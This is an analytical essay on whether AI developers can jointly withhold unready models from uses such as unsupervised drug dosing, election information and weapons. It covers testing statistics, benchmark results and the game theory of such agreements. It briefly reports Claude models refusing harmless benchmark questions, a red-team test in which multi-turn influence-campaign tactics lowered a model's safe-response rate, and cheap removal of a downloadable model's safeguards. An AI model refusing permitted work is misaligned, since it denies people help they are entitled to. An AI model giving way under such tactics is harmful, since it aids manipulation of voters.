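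Critics also fear regulatory capture. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing would protect incumbents, and favors letting practitioners develop standards from experience. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's evolving rules for medical AI are already raising barriers to entry. Funding adds to the concern, because the Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year to run and suggests that industry fees may have to help pay for it.

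Its separate review of other sectors recommends that regulators and independent bodies develop the test methods themselves. The review also finds that regulators can be less effective when they have to promote goals that conflict with safety. By that standard, Utah has a problem, because the office that supervises its trials has an official duty both to foster innovation and to protect the public. Separating the two duties is sensible but not sufficient. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, yet two decades later the agency certified the 737 MAX, whose design flaws contributed to two fatal crashes. Outside scrutiny also helps, whether from a medical board or from competitors, as when nuclear operators inspect one another's plants.

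The law's reach is also limited. An American regulator cannot recall a model that anyone can download, and it has little power over a developer abroad. But a rule about a use can bind a hospital whichever model it runs, because the hospital is easy to find, holds a licence and has a lot to lose. If a hospital used a downloaded model for overnight dosing, a declaration by three developers would not affect it, but a legal ban on unapproved dosing would.

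Binding the customer is much harder when the customer is the government. The Pentagon buys military AI and writes the main American policy on autonomous weapons, so only Congress could set a standard that the Pentagon could not waive, and that law would not bind other countries' armed forces. Developers who want to keep an unready model out of such weapons may therefore have to rely on their own refusal for much longer than developers of a dosing product would.

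## Whether a lack of readiness can be measured and agreed

A regulator or a group of developers would have to set an acceptable failure rate for a product and measure its actual rate before clearing it for use. Competitors would also have to accept the result when it favours one of them.

### What a readiness standard has to specify

A standard that outsiders can check has six parts. The table fills them in for the overnight dosing product, with invented figures.

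| Part | For overnight dosing |
|---|---|
| Use case | Adjusting antibiotic doses for adult inpatients with kidney injury, with no clinician checking the order |
| Error that counts | A dose likely to cause serious harm; smaller disagreements go into a separate count |
| Tolerable rate | Fewer than one such error in 10,000 orders |
| Comparison | The hospital's own night staff, working on the same cases |
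| Test conditions | Past cases the developer has never seen, some with missing blood results, run on the exact version and settings for sale |
| Margin for doubt | The product passes only if the results rule out a higher error rate with 95 percent confidence |

A developer and a critic could honestly report very different failure rates from the same test, depending on which errors they count. In a study published in May 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 percent failed.

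Developers can also manipulate the comparison. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that accident rates for human drivers vary widely with conditions, so makers of self-driving cars have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline. They might compare their cars on easy roads with human drivers on all roads. A dosing firm could likewise compare its product's results on routine cases with the night staff's results on all cases.

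### How many clean trials are enough

A product that gets all *n* test cases right could still have a true failure rate above zero, because the testers may have missed the cases it gets wrong. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent, called the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

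A thousand trials without a failure support only the claim that a product fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. At 10,000 decisions a day, it could still fail up to 30 times a day. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. The 250 requests in the first stage of Utah's Legion Health trial could show, at best, that physicians would disagree with the AI less than 1.2 percent of the time.

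The classic application is to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that aerospace engineers had published work on the same limit almost a quarter of a century before the RAND report.

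Companies can show much sooner that their cars cause no more injuries than human drivers do, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. A few million miles without an injury would be enough. A dosing standard could similarly count dangerous doses instead of deaths, although somebody would then have to show how often a dangerous dose harms a patient.

The failure rate that a test can support also depends on the confidence level required. Kalra and Paddock note that 95 and 99 percent are common choices, but that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent for components. At 50 percent, 1,000 trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.07 percent. The same trials would make the product look four times safer than they would at 95 percent confidence.

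Dosing trials are cheaper than test drives, because a computer can run thousands of cases overnight. Establishing the right answers takes longer. If a pharmacist needed ten minutes per case, 30,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. A group of large developers could easily pay for that. Weapons are much harder to test, because a realistic trial needs vehicles, people and a firing range, and a simulation is only useful if it resembles combat.

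Showing that a product is unready takes far less testing than showing that it is ready. If a product fails only once in 10,000 cases, the chance of two or more failures in 1,000 trials is under half a percent, so two failures would be strong evidence that it doesn't meet the standard. Developers might agree after a week of testing that a bad product isn't ready, but need months to agree that a good one is. Until then, the good product would also count as "not ready", because readiness requires evidence. A declaration should therefore say whether a product has failed the test or just hasn't finished it.

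### Changing conditions and adversaries

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, which is often untrue. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and ballot procedures differ between states, counties and precincts, and change with every election. A chatbot could pass a voting test in one election and give many of the same answers in the next, when they are wrong. In a hospital, a new guideline or an unusual outbreak could similarly make a dosing product's previously correct answers wrong.

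Adversaries are a bigger problem because they look for the cases that fail. Suppose a targeting system misreads one vehicle marking in 10,000. Testers might reasonably accept that rate, but an enemy who discovers the marking can paint it on every truck. The failure rate in battle could then be close to 100 percent, even though the testers calculated the original rate correctly.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives a milder example. In April the company tested whether Claude would refuse harmful requests about elections and help with legitimate ones. Its Opus 4.7 model responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, which by the 3/*n* rule suggests a failure rate below 0.5 percent. Anthropic then simulated longer conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics used in influence campaigns. The same model responded appropriately 94 percent of the time, so it failed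 at least 12 times as often as the first result would suggest. The two tests covered different tasks, but publishing only the first would have misled readers about how Claude handles determined opponents.

For weapons, a count of trials without failure is not enough to establish readiness. The standard would also need a team that tries to make the system fail, and an agreed way to judge whether the team tried hard enough. That judgment is harder to quantify, so rivals could more easily disagree about it.

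### Getting it right every time

Even without an adversary, a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

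The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on the 16-answer consistency measure. A small difference on single tries could become a large one on consistency. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by under 7 percentage points on single tries and by 29 on consistency.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row about 61 percent of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Clustering makes it easier for a developer to find and fix a weakness, or to exclude the cases it affects. But it also means that running ten dosing cases 100 times each is not equivalent to 1,000 independent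 trials, because an eleventh case might fail every time.

The scores do not estimate everyday reliability, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also do not show that people are more reliable, because nobody tested the human volunteers for consistency. Working individually and without tools, the volunteers got 91 percent of the original questions right on one attempt.

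However, people and models found different questions hard. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, while people were most accurate on visual questions. A dosing product could therefore match the night staff's overall error rate and still misread a scanned chart that any nurse could read. A good standard would limit the error rate on important kinds of cases as well as overall.

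### Seven chatbots on how to vote

A test of AI products on voting questions comes closer to measuring readiness for a single use. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to question ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers asked questions exactly as Google's autocomplete suggested them, and gathered more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

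Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. Only 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Here too, the error rate depends on which errors are counted.

The products differed even more. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner does not give rates for the other four products. If the researchers sampled all seven equally, those four must have averaged about 7 percent, so ChatGPT was probably not the most accurate.

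NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the developers' replies. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's reply raises a fair question about what counts as "Claude" in such a test. On its own website, the company adds standing instructions to every conversation, and when people ask about voting, it shows them a banner linking to a nonpartisan voter guide. A firm that builds on the bare model has to supply its own safeguards. But if the nonprofit is right about the web results, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate.

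Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, concluded that systems which get basic facts wrong "should not be in the business of providing them." In May, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) had also given several products a single verdict. A joint declaration that did the same would hide a large difference between products. A voter who gave up ChatGPT in response would lose a much better source than one who gave up Claude, and the developer of the worst product would avoid comparison with its rivals.

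Even a judgment about one product may be too broad, because the product might be ready to help people register to vote in English but not in Spanish. The chatbots refused or otherwise failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

Developers can allow for these differences in a joint declaration by setting one standard for the use and publishing a separate result for each product. If no product had yet passed, they could still say so together. Once a product passed, the joint statement would no longer apply to it.

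### Agreeing on a pass mark

Competitors might agree on a test and still argue about the pass mark, because each can work out which products a given mark would let through. Suppose, for example, that developers had to choose a pass mark for the 16-answer measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, although it is not a readiness test for any use. The last column counts only models whose 95 percent confidence interval is entirely at or above the mark.

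| Pass mark | Models that reach it | Models that reach it with a margin for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 from OpenAI | None |
| 75 percent | 5 from OpenAI, 3 from Google | 3 from OpenAI, 1 from Google |
| 60 percent | 5 from OpenAI, 4 from Google, 3 from Anthropic | 5 from OpenAI, 4 from Google, 1 from Anthropic |

OpenAI would have a commercial reason to prefer 75 percent, and Anthropic to prefer 60 percent. Each could defend its choice on grounds of safety or usefulness.

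Developers could also disagree about how to count refusals. Only Anthropic's models refused any of these harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than 4 percentage points. In a hospital, a refusal that sends the order to a pharmacist is much better than a wrong dose, so Anthropic would have a good argument for counting refusals separately, though a hospital with no pharmacist at night might reasonably disagree.

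The best protection is for the developers to set the pass mark and the counting rules before anyone sees the scores. The mark should be based on something other than their own products, such as the error rate of the hospital's current staff and the amount of risk a regulator will accept. If the developers cannot agree on a mark even then, they can still publish the error rates and let each hospital apply its own.

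### Updates and expiry dates

A test result applies to the version tested. Koopman warns that every software update to a self-driving car could invalidate what people have learned from earlier driving, and AI developers update their products frequently. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in late July 2026 and published their results four months later. Developers released 16 of the 18 models in the study after collection ended. Google retired another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, after the researchers had used it to screen questions, and redirected requests for it to a successor. A product built on the old model could have started running on a different one without its owner changing anything.

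Test results can also depend on a model's settings. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and a software firm might choose a lower one to save money. When Kelly and colleagues changed this setting from high to low on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's consistency score fell from 81 to 63 percent. Passing a test at the high setting would therefore be poor evidence about a product that runs at the low one.

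The model is also only one part of the product. On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. Gardner published the October results six days later, so ChatGPT's rate of one in ten may come from a version that voters could no longer use. Richardson, in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, describes a similar arrangement that supplies official data to Google's AI products.

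Older verdicts can be badly out of date. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects (2024) had election officials and other experts judge five models' answers to questions that voters might ask. PBS News reported that they rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. According to Fortune (2024), Gemini got nearly two-thirds wrong and was among the three worst. In the 2026 test, Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors, so Gemini was no longer near the bottom. The two groups used different questions and methods, so their error rates shouldn't be compared directly, but anyone who used the 2024 ranking to choose a chatbot in 2026 could have chosen badly.

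A pass should therefore expire when the developer changes the model, its settings or an important source of data. The developer would then have to test the new version on fresh cases, since it could have tuned the product to the old ones. If the standard required 30,000 clean trials, a developer that updated its model every month would need 30,000 new cases a month. It could instead offer hospitals a version it promised not to change for a year. Small changes might need only a shorter test, if the testers had good reason to think the changes did not affect dosing.

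A finding that a product is unready also needs an expiry date, or it will still apply after the product has changed. The developer should be able to ask for a new test as soon as it has a better version. Regular monitoring would catch unannounced changes. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for such monitoring in politics, so that the public can understand how AI systems affect it and have a say.

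### Who runs the test and who lifts the restriction

Developers can test their own products quickly, but they also choose what to measure. In April, Anthropic found that its models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time when people asked about the midterms, and concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information." It did not report whether the answers were correct. In October, the nonprofit checked Claude's answers and found an error or outdated fact in a third of those about voting.

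Outside testers have fewer commercial reasons to be lenient, but they can make mistakes or test the wrong version. After Forum AI's study in May, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). That request is reasonable, and testers could show each developer its product's wrong answers so that it can challenge the marking, while keeping the remaining questions secret for later tests.

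*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a test can be credible even when a competitor writes it. Google's researchers used a Gemini model to mark the answers, which might have favoured their own company. They had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3 percent as possibly right. OpenAI's models took the top two places. The researchers have also kept about four-fifths of the questions private so developers cannot train their models on them.

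A government test would carry more authority, but it could serve as an exit criterion only if it were published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* describes a new US system in which agencies assess the cyber capabilities of AI models internally and keep the work classified. Secrecy may be necessary there, and probably would be for weapons too, but outsiders would have to take the results on trust. The Federation has separately proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. If developers jointly hired an auditor, such a body could choose it for them, so none of them could shop around for a lenient one.

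The developers should not vote on when to lift the restriction, since a company whose product had failed could use its vote to hold back a better rival. It would be fairer to lift it automatically for each product when the independent tester publishes a pass, much as the FDA approves a drug for one indication at a time. If the product later made too many dangerous errors on real wards, the restriction should return automatically.

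## When an agreement to withhold holds and when it breaks

Developers that have agreed on a test, a pass mark and an independent tester may still not wait for the result. Suppose several have promised to withhold their models from overnight drug dosing until a product passes, and a software firm then offers one of them a large contract to start now. Whether that developer accepts will depend mainly on what the sale would earn, how soon its rivals would find out, and what it would lose when they did.

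### A dilemma or a question of trust

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this problem. In both, two developers each decide once whether to withhold or sell, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented payoffs for one developer, in millions of dollars a year, including legal costs and any effect on its other business.

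| Game and choice | Rival withholds | Rival sells |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: withhold | 10 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: sell | 30 | 4 |
| Assurance game: withhold | 10 | 1 |
| Assurance game: sell | 7 | 4 |

If both developers withhold, each earns 10 because hospitals keep trusting and buying their other products. If both sell, they compete on price and share the blame for accidents, so each earns only 4.

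In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer always earns more by selling: 30 instead of 10 if its rival withholds, and 4 instead of 1 if its rival sells. Both developers therefore sell and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had withheld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Albert Tucker with the story about prison sentences that usually illustrates the game. A joint declaration does not help unless it changes the payoffs, because a developer that knows its rival will withhold gains even more by selling.

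The only difference in the assurance game is that a developer that sells alone earns 7 instead of 30, perhaps because it faces the lawsuits alone and cautious hospitals avoid it. Each developer now prefers to withhold if its rival withholds and to sell if its rival sells. *The Stag Hunt*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is named after the usual illustration, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all work together, but each can catch a hare alone, and anyone who waits for the stag while the others chase hares goes hungry. Skyrms describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit.

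The trust required in the assurance game depends on the payoffs. If a developer thinks its rival will withhold with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from withholding and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from selling. These are equal when *p* is 0.5, so the developer should withhold if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose there are four rivals and a sale by any of them would spoil the arrangement. If each is 80 percent likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all four refuse is only 41 percent. If a public declaration raised each rival's likelihood to 90 percent, the chance would rise to 66 percent, which is enough. The developers could also agree that the promise takes effect only when all five have signed, so nobody has to commit first.

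### Which game describes a use

A prisoner's dilemma differs from a stag hunt in how well a company does if it goes ahead after all its rivals have held back. In July, Axios called the pressure on AI companies "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company that slowed down alone would risk defeat, but a company that holds back alone does badly in both games.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such games, treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game. One scenario presents lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma between two states, in which a state does best if it speeds up while its rival keeps to a limit, and worst if the positions are reversed. Those payoffs are assumptions, and they don't carry over directly to companies, because a developer that refuses a weapons contract loses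 a customer, whereas a state that falls behind might lose a war. American developers could therefore be in an assurance game with one another even if their government is in a prisoner's dilemma with China's.

One could find out which game describes a particular use by comparing what a customer would pay the only willing supplier with that supplier's likely costs. For overnight dosing, a liability insurer's quote would be very informative. If insurance for a lone seller cost more than the contract was worth, the developers would mostly need reassurance that the others would also withhold. If the contract paid several times the cost, they would need a way to enforce the promise.

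Past behaviour is also evidence, though it can be ambiguous. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic refused. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, although OpenAI could not have counted on a general refusal because xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules on medical decisions. This suggests an assurance game, in which each company would withhold its product as long as the other did, or even that each would refuse this use whatever its rival did. But a rule is easy to keep when nobody is offering much money to break it. The evidence would be stronger if both companies had turned down a large contract for unsupervised dosing.

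### What a defector gains and loses over time

A single decision leaves out the future. Developers deal with one another for years, so a company that defects by selling may lose the benefits of restraint later. The following simple model weighs that loss against the immediate gain:

- *R* is what a developer earns each year while everyone withholds.
- *T* is what it earns each year by selling secretly while the others withhold.
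- *P* is what it earns each year after they discover the sale and everyone starts selling.
- *k* is the number of years before they discover it.
- *d* is the weight the developer gives to a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. A company that wants a 10 percent annual return has a *d* of 1/1.10, or about 0.91.

A developer that keeps its promise earns *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). A defector earns *T* for *k* years and *P* from then on, which adds up to [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise pays at least as well when *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ, or, rearranged:

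*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The next table keeps *R* at 10 and *P* at 4, as in the dosing example, and varies the rest.

| Case | *T* | *k* | Smallest *d* at which restraint holds | Equivalent annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | 30 | 1 year | 0.77 | 30 percent |
| Large contract | 100 | 1 year | 0.94 | 7 percent |
| Secret contract | 30 | 3 years | 0.92 | 9 percent |
| Ordinary contract with an immediate penalty of 20 | 30 | 1 year | Holds at any *d* | Any |

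A company that wants a 15 percent return (a *d* of about 0.87) would keep the promise in the ordinary case but break it for the large contract or the secret one. Defecting on the ordinary contract brings in an extra 20 in the first year and then costs 6 a year, so the losses cancel the gain in a little over three years, ignoring interest. This takes 15 years for the large contract and 10 for the secret one, and few technology companies plan that far ahead.

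The penalty of 20 works because it reduces the defector's first-year income from 30 to 10, exactly what it would have earned by withholding. After that, it earns less than it would have by withholding. The penalty has to be larger for a larger contract, and it has to come quickly. Against the large contract, a penalty of 20 would reduce the required *d* only from 0.94 to 0.92. If the defector in the ordinary case paid the penalty a year later, the agreement would hold only with a *d* of at least 0.58, which a company desperate for cash might not have.

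*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives a condition of the same form for companies that keep prices high without an open agreement. The mathematics does not depend on whether the restraint helps or harms the public. But unlike members of a cartel, developers that withhold their models from a use earn nothing from it, so *R* has to come from elsewhere, such as hospitals' continuing trust or a healthier market once products pass. If *R* is no higher than *P*, the developers have nothing to lose from general selling, so the threat of it does not deter them from breaking the agreement.

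The model also has no end date, while a withholding agreement is supposed to end. If everyone knew that the restriction would end on a fixed day, a developer that sold in the final year would lose no future restraint from its rivals, so it would sell. Its rivals could foresee this and sell the year before, and so on back to the start. A restriction that ends when a product passes a test avoids a fixed date, but the prospect of an early end still weakens it. Suppose a developer gives next year a weight of 0.9, and there is a one-in-five chance that the agreement will have ended by then anyway. The effective weight is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is too low even for the ordinary contract. The developers could counter this by making a defector wait an extra year before its product could take the test.

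### How long business agreements last

Cartels give a rough idea of how long such promises last. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports an average of about five years across a range of studies, though many cartels broke up within a year and some lasted for decades. The figures are approximate, partly because economists know most about the cartels that prosecutors caught. An agreement that lasted five years would probably allow enough time for good trials of a dosing product, but one that broke up within a year probably would not.

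Cartels broke up more often because new companies entered the market, or because members could not agree on how to adapt to new conditions, than because members cheated. Both problems could be worse for AI developers. A cartel attracts newcomers by charging too much, but developers who withhold a product leave a newcomer the whole market for that use. And a developer with a nearly finished dosing product gives up much more by withholding it than one that has barely started, so it will want different terms. Letting each product pass the test on its own would ease that conflict.

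Members of successful cartels also put more effort into monitoring one another than into punishing cheats. Some regularly reported their sales to one another or to a third party. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may have caused some of those collapses, or it may have been a symptom of an agreement already in trouble. Either way, developers should not rely solely on the threat that all of them will sell if one does, since carrying it out would put the unready product into every hospital.

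The same study found that cartels were sensitive to changes in how much individual members valued the future, but not to market interest rates. One signatory that is running out of money could therefore endanger an agreement even if the other companies are patient.

### Five factors that help companies cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety. They had in mind companies racing to develop AI, which might spend too little on safety to avoid falling behind. The factors also apply to withholding a product from one use:

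- High trust means that each company expects the others to cooperate. A developer might trust an independent auditor's report that nobody is supplying unsupervised dosing more than a rival's assurance.
- Shared upside means that companies gain more when they all cooperate. Developers would gain more from waiting if hospitals promised to buy products that passed.
- Low exposure means that a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't. Refusing one dosing contract leaves most of a large developer's business intact, but a small company that sells only dosing software could go bankrupt.
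- Low advantage means that a company gains little by defecting while others cooperate. If hospitals bought only products that had passed, an early seller would find few customers.
- Shared downside means that everyone suffers if nobody cooperates. One well-publicised death might make hospitals suspicious of every company's medical AI.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. European Union law required electronics makers to stop using lead solder in products sold there, so those that complied had little to fear from a competitor that kept using it. A company that makes USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its connectors would not fit most devices. Incompatibility would not deter a company from selling an untested product for unsupervised dosing, because the product would connect to a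 hospital's computers as easily as a tested one. Somebody would have to create a disadvantage, for example by making a test result a condition of insurance.

Almost every factor is less favorable to an agreement on autonomous weapons. The contracts can be large, a government may punish a company that refuses, and secrecy makes it hard to know what rivals are supplying. The shared downside is also weaker if accidents stay classified, because the public would not know about them.

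Askell and colleagues also point out that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. In the dosing example, suppose the developers give next year a weight of 0.9, and each will keep withholding only if the other did so in the first year. If the rival withholds, withholding is worth 100 in total and defecting 66. If the rival sells from the start, withholding is worth 37 and selling 40. The better choice now depends on what the rival does, so trust matters. Withholding is the better choice if a developer thinks the chance that its rival will withhold is above about 8 percent. With a weight of 0.8, still above the minimum of 0.77, that threshold rises to about 43 percent. An agreement that barely meets the minimum can therefore fail if a rumour makes one developer doubt the other.

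Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is too simple. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, defect without meaning to, or disagree about whether anyone has broken the agreement. A developer could sell a model for writing discharge letters and later learn that the hospital was using it to set doses. Its rivals would see the model being used for a forbidden purpose and might start selling for that purpose too. Because one apparent defection can lead to others in this way, a good agreement would give the developer a few weeks to stop the use before anyone treated it as a defector.

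Ivaldi and colleagues note that a company that loses sales cannot always tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell. To discourage cheating, cartel members may have to start a price war after any bad year, even if nobody cheated. Similarly, if a hospital suddenly stopped asking for an overnight product, developers might not know whether a rival had supplied it or the hospital no longer wanted it. An auditor who could check the contracts would spare them from guessing.

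### What rivals should know about each other

More information is not always better. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

In a mathematical model of a race between AI developers, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know about each other's skill. In one example, there are two teams, each regards losing to the other as no better than a disaster, and differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as differences in precaution. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows a rival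 is close behind has a reason to take risks. Without that knowledge, it cannot tell whether cutting precautions would make a difference.

The result has exceptions. When the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, knowing each other's skill can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Less hostility reduces the danger in every version of the model.

In most uses of AI, several products can share the market, as several dosing products could. A hospital chain that planned to choose one supplier for ten years would create something closer to a race with a single winner. A developer that learned a rival's product was about to pass the test might sell the chain its own unfinished product first.

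An agreement can still include monitoring. The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas the signatories to an agreement mainly need to know whether anyone is selling. An auditor could report violations immediately and publish error rates when a product finishes its test, without revealing how close unfinished products are to passing. Hospitals would still get the results they need, and developers would have less reason to panic about a rival's progress. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust, so the developers would need to agree beforehand on what the auditor may keep confidential.

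### Customers who punish, and employees who object

So far the customer has only offered money. A powerful customer can also make refusal more expensive, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. In the dosing example, suppose a large customer took away other business worth 3 a year from every developer that withheld. *R* would fall from 10 to 7, and the required *d* would rise from 0.77 to 0.88. If the customer took away 6, *R* would equal *P*, and the agreement would fail however patient the developers were.

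A customer can also undermine restraint by changing how it buys. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among manufacturers. Bulk buying makes each order worth more to win, and the losers have to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. A defence ministry could do the same to a joint refusal by offering one very large contract every five years instead of a small one each year.

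*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) considers the problem from the military's side and warns that a supplier can influence military decisions by restricting a model's use, updating it or threatening to withdraw it, especially after the military has built its work around that model. It proposes making models replaceable. A ministry could then move quickly from a developer that refused to one that accepted, which would make both punishment and defection easier. But a ministry that punished every good supplier would cut itself off from the best models, so the threat of punishment is most credible against a developer that refuses alone.

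Employees can give a developer a reason to keep the agreement. If selling to a weapons programme would make a developer lose researchers who cost 20 to replace, the effect is the same as the penalty of 20 in the table. The letters and the resignation that followed the Pentagon dispute suggest that developers do face this cost, though nobody has estimated it. It has not been enough on its own to stop OpenAI and Google from signing Pentagon deals.

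Secret contracts weaken pressure from employees, who can object only to what they know about. That pressure also depends on how much people care about the use. Hundreds of engineers signed letters about autonomous weapons, but it seems unlikely that as many would sign one about antibiotic doses for patients with kidney injury. For uses like that, insurers and hospital pharmacists are likely to matter more than public campaigns.

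### Suppliers outside the agreement

The most difficult suppliers outside an agreement are those that publish their models for anyone to download, and the best of these models now come from China. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on how widely American companies use these Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen want the United States to build its own alternatives, so they had a reason to stress the danger of the Chinese ones, but many of the details came from the companies themselves.

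IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one. This makes withholding harder, because a developer without a contract has no terms to enforce and no customer to cut off.

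It can also be hard to tell which model a product uses. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A hospital could likewise buy a dosing product without knowing whose model it uses. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, which would help both auditors and buyers.

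These examples show how easily companies adopt downloadable models, but not that they would trust them with dangerous work. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and a wrong answer about a holiday booking is much less serious than a wrong dose of medicine.

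The evidence from cybersecurity is more worrying. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in software, and withheld it from general release because of the danger. By September, about five months later, an American developer had reported that a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee adds that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

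Outside suppliers also make signatories more likely to defect. If a signatory expects a downloadable model to take over the market next year, it has less to lose by selling now. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same effect in cartels, where the more likely a newcomer is to enter, the more patient the members have to be for the agreement to hold. Inviting more developers to sign would leave fewer outsiders but add more companies that might defect.

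### When refusing still helps

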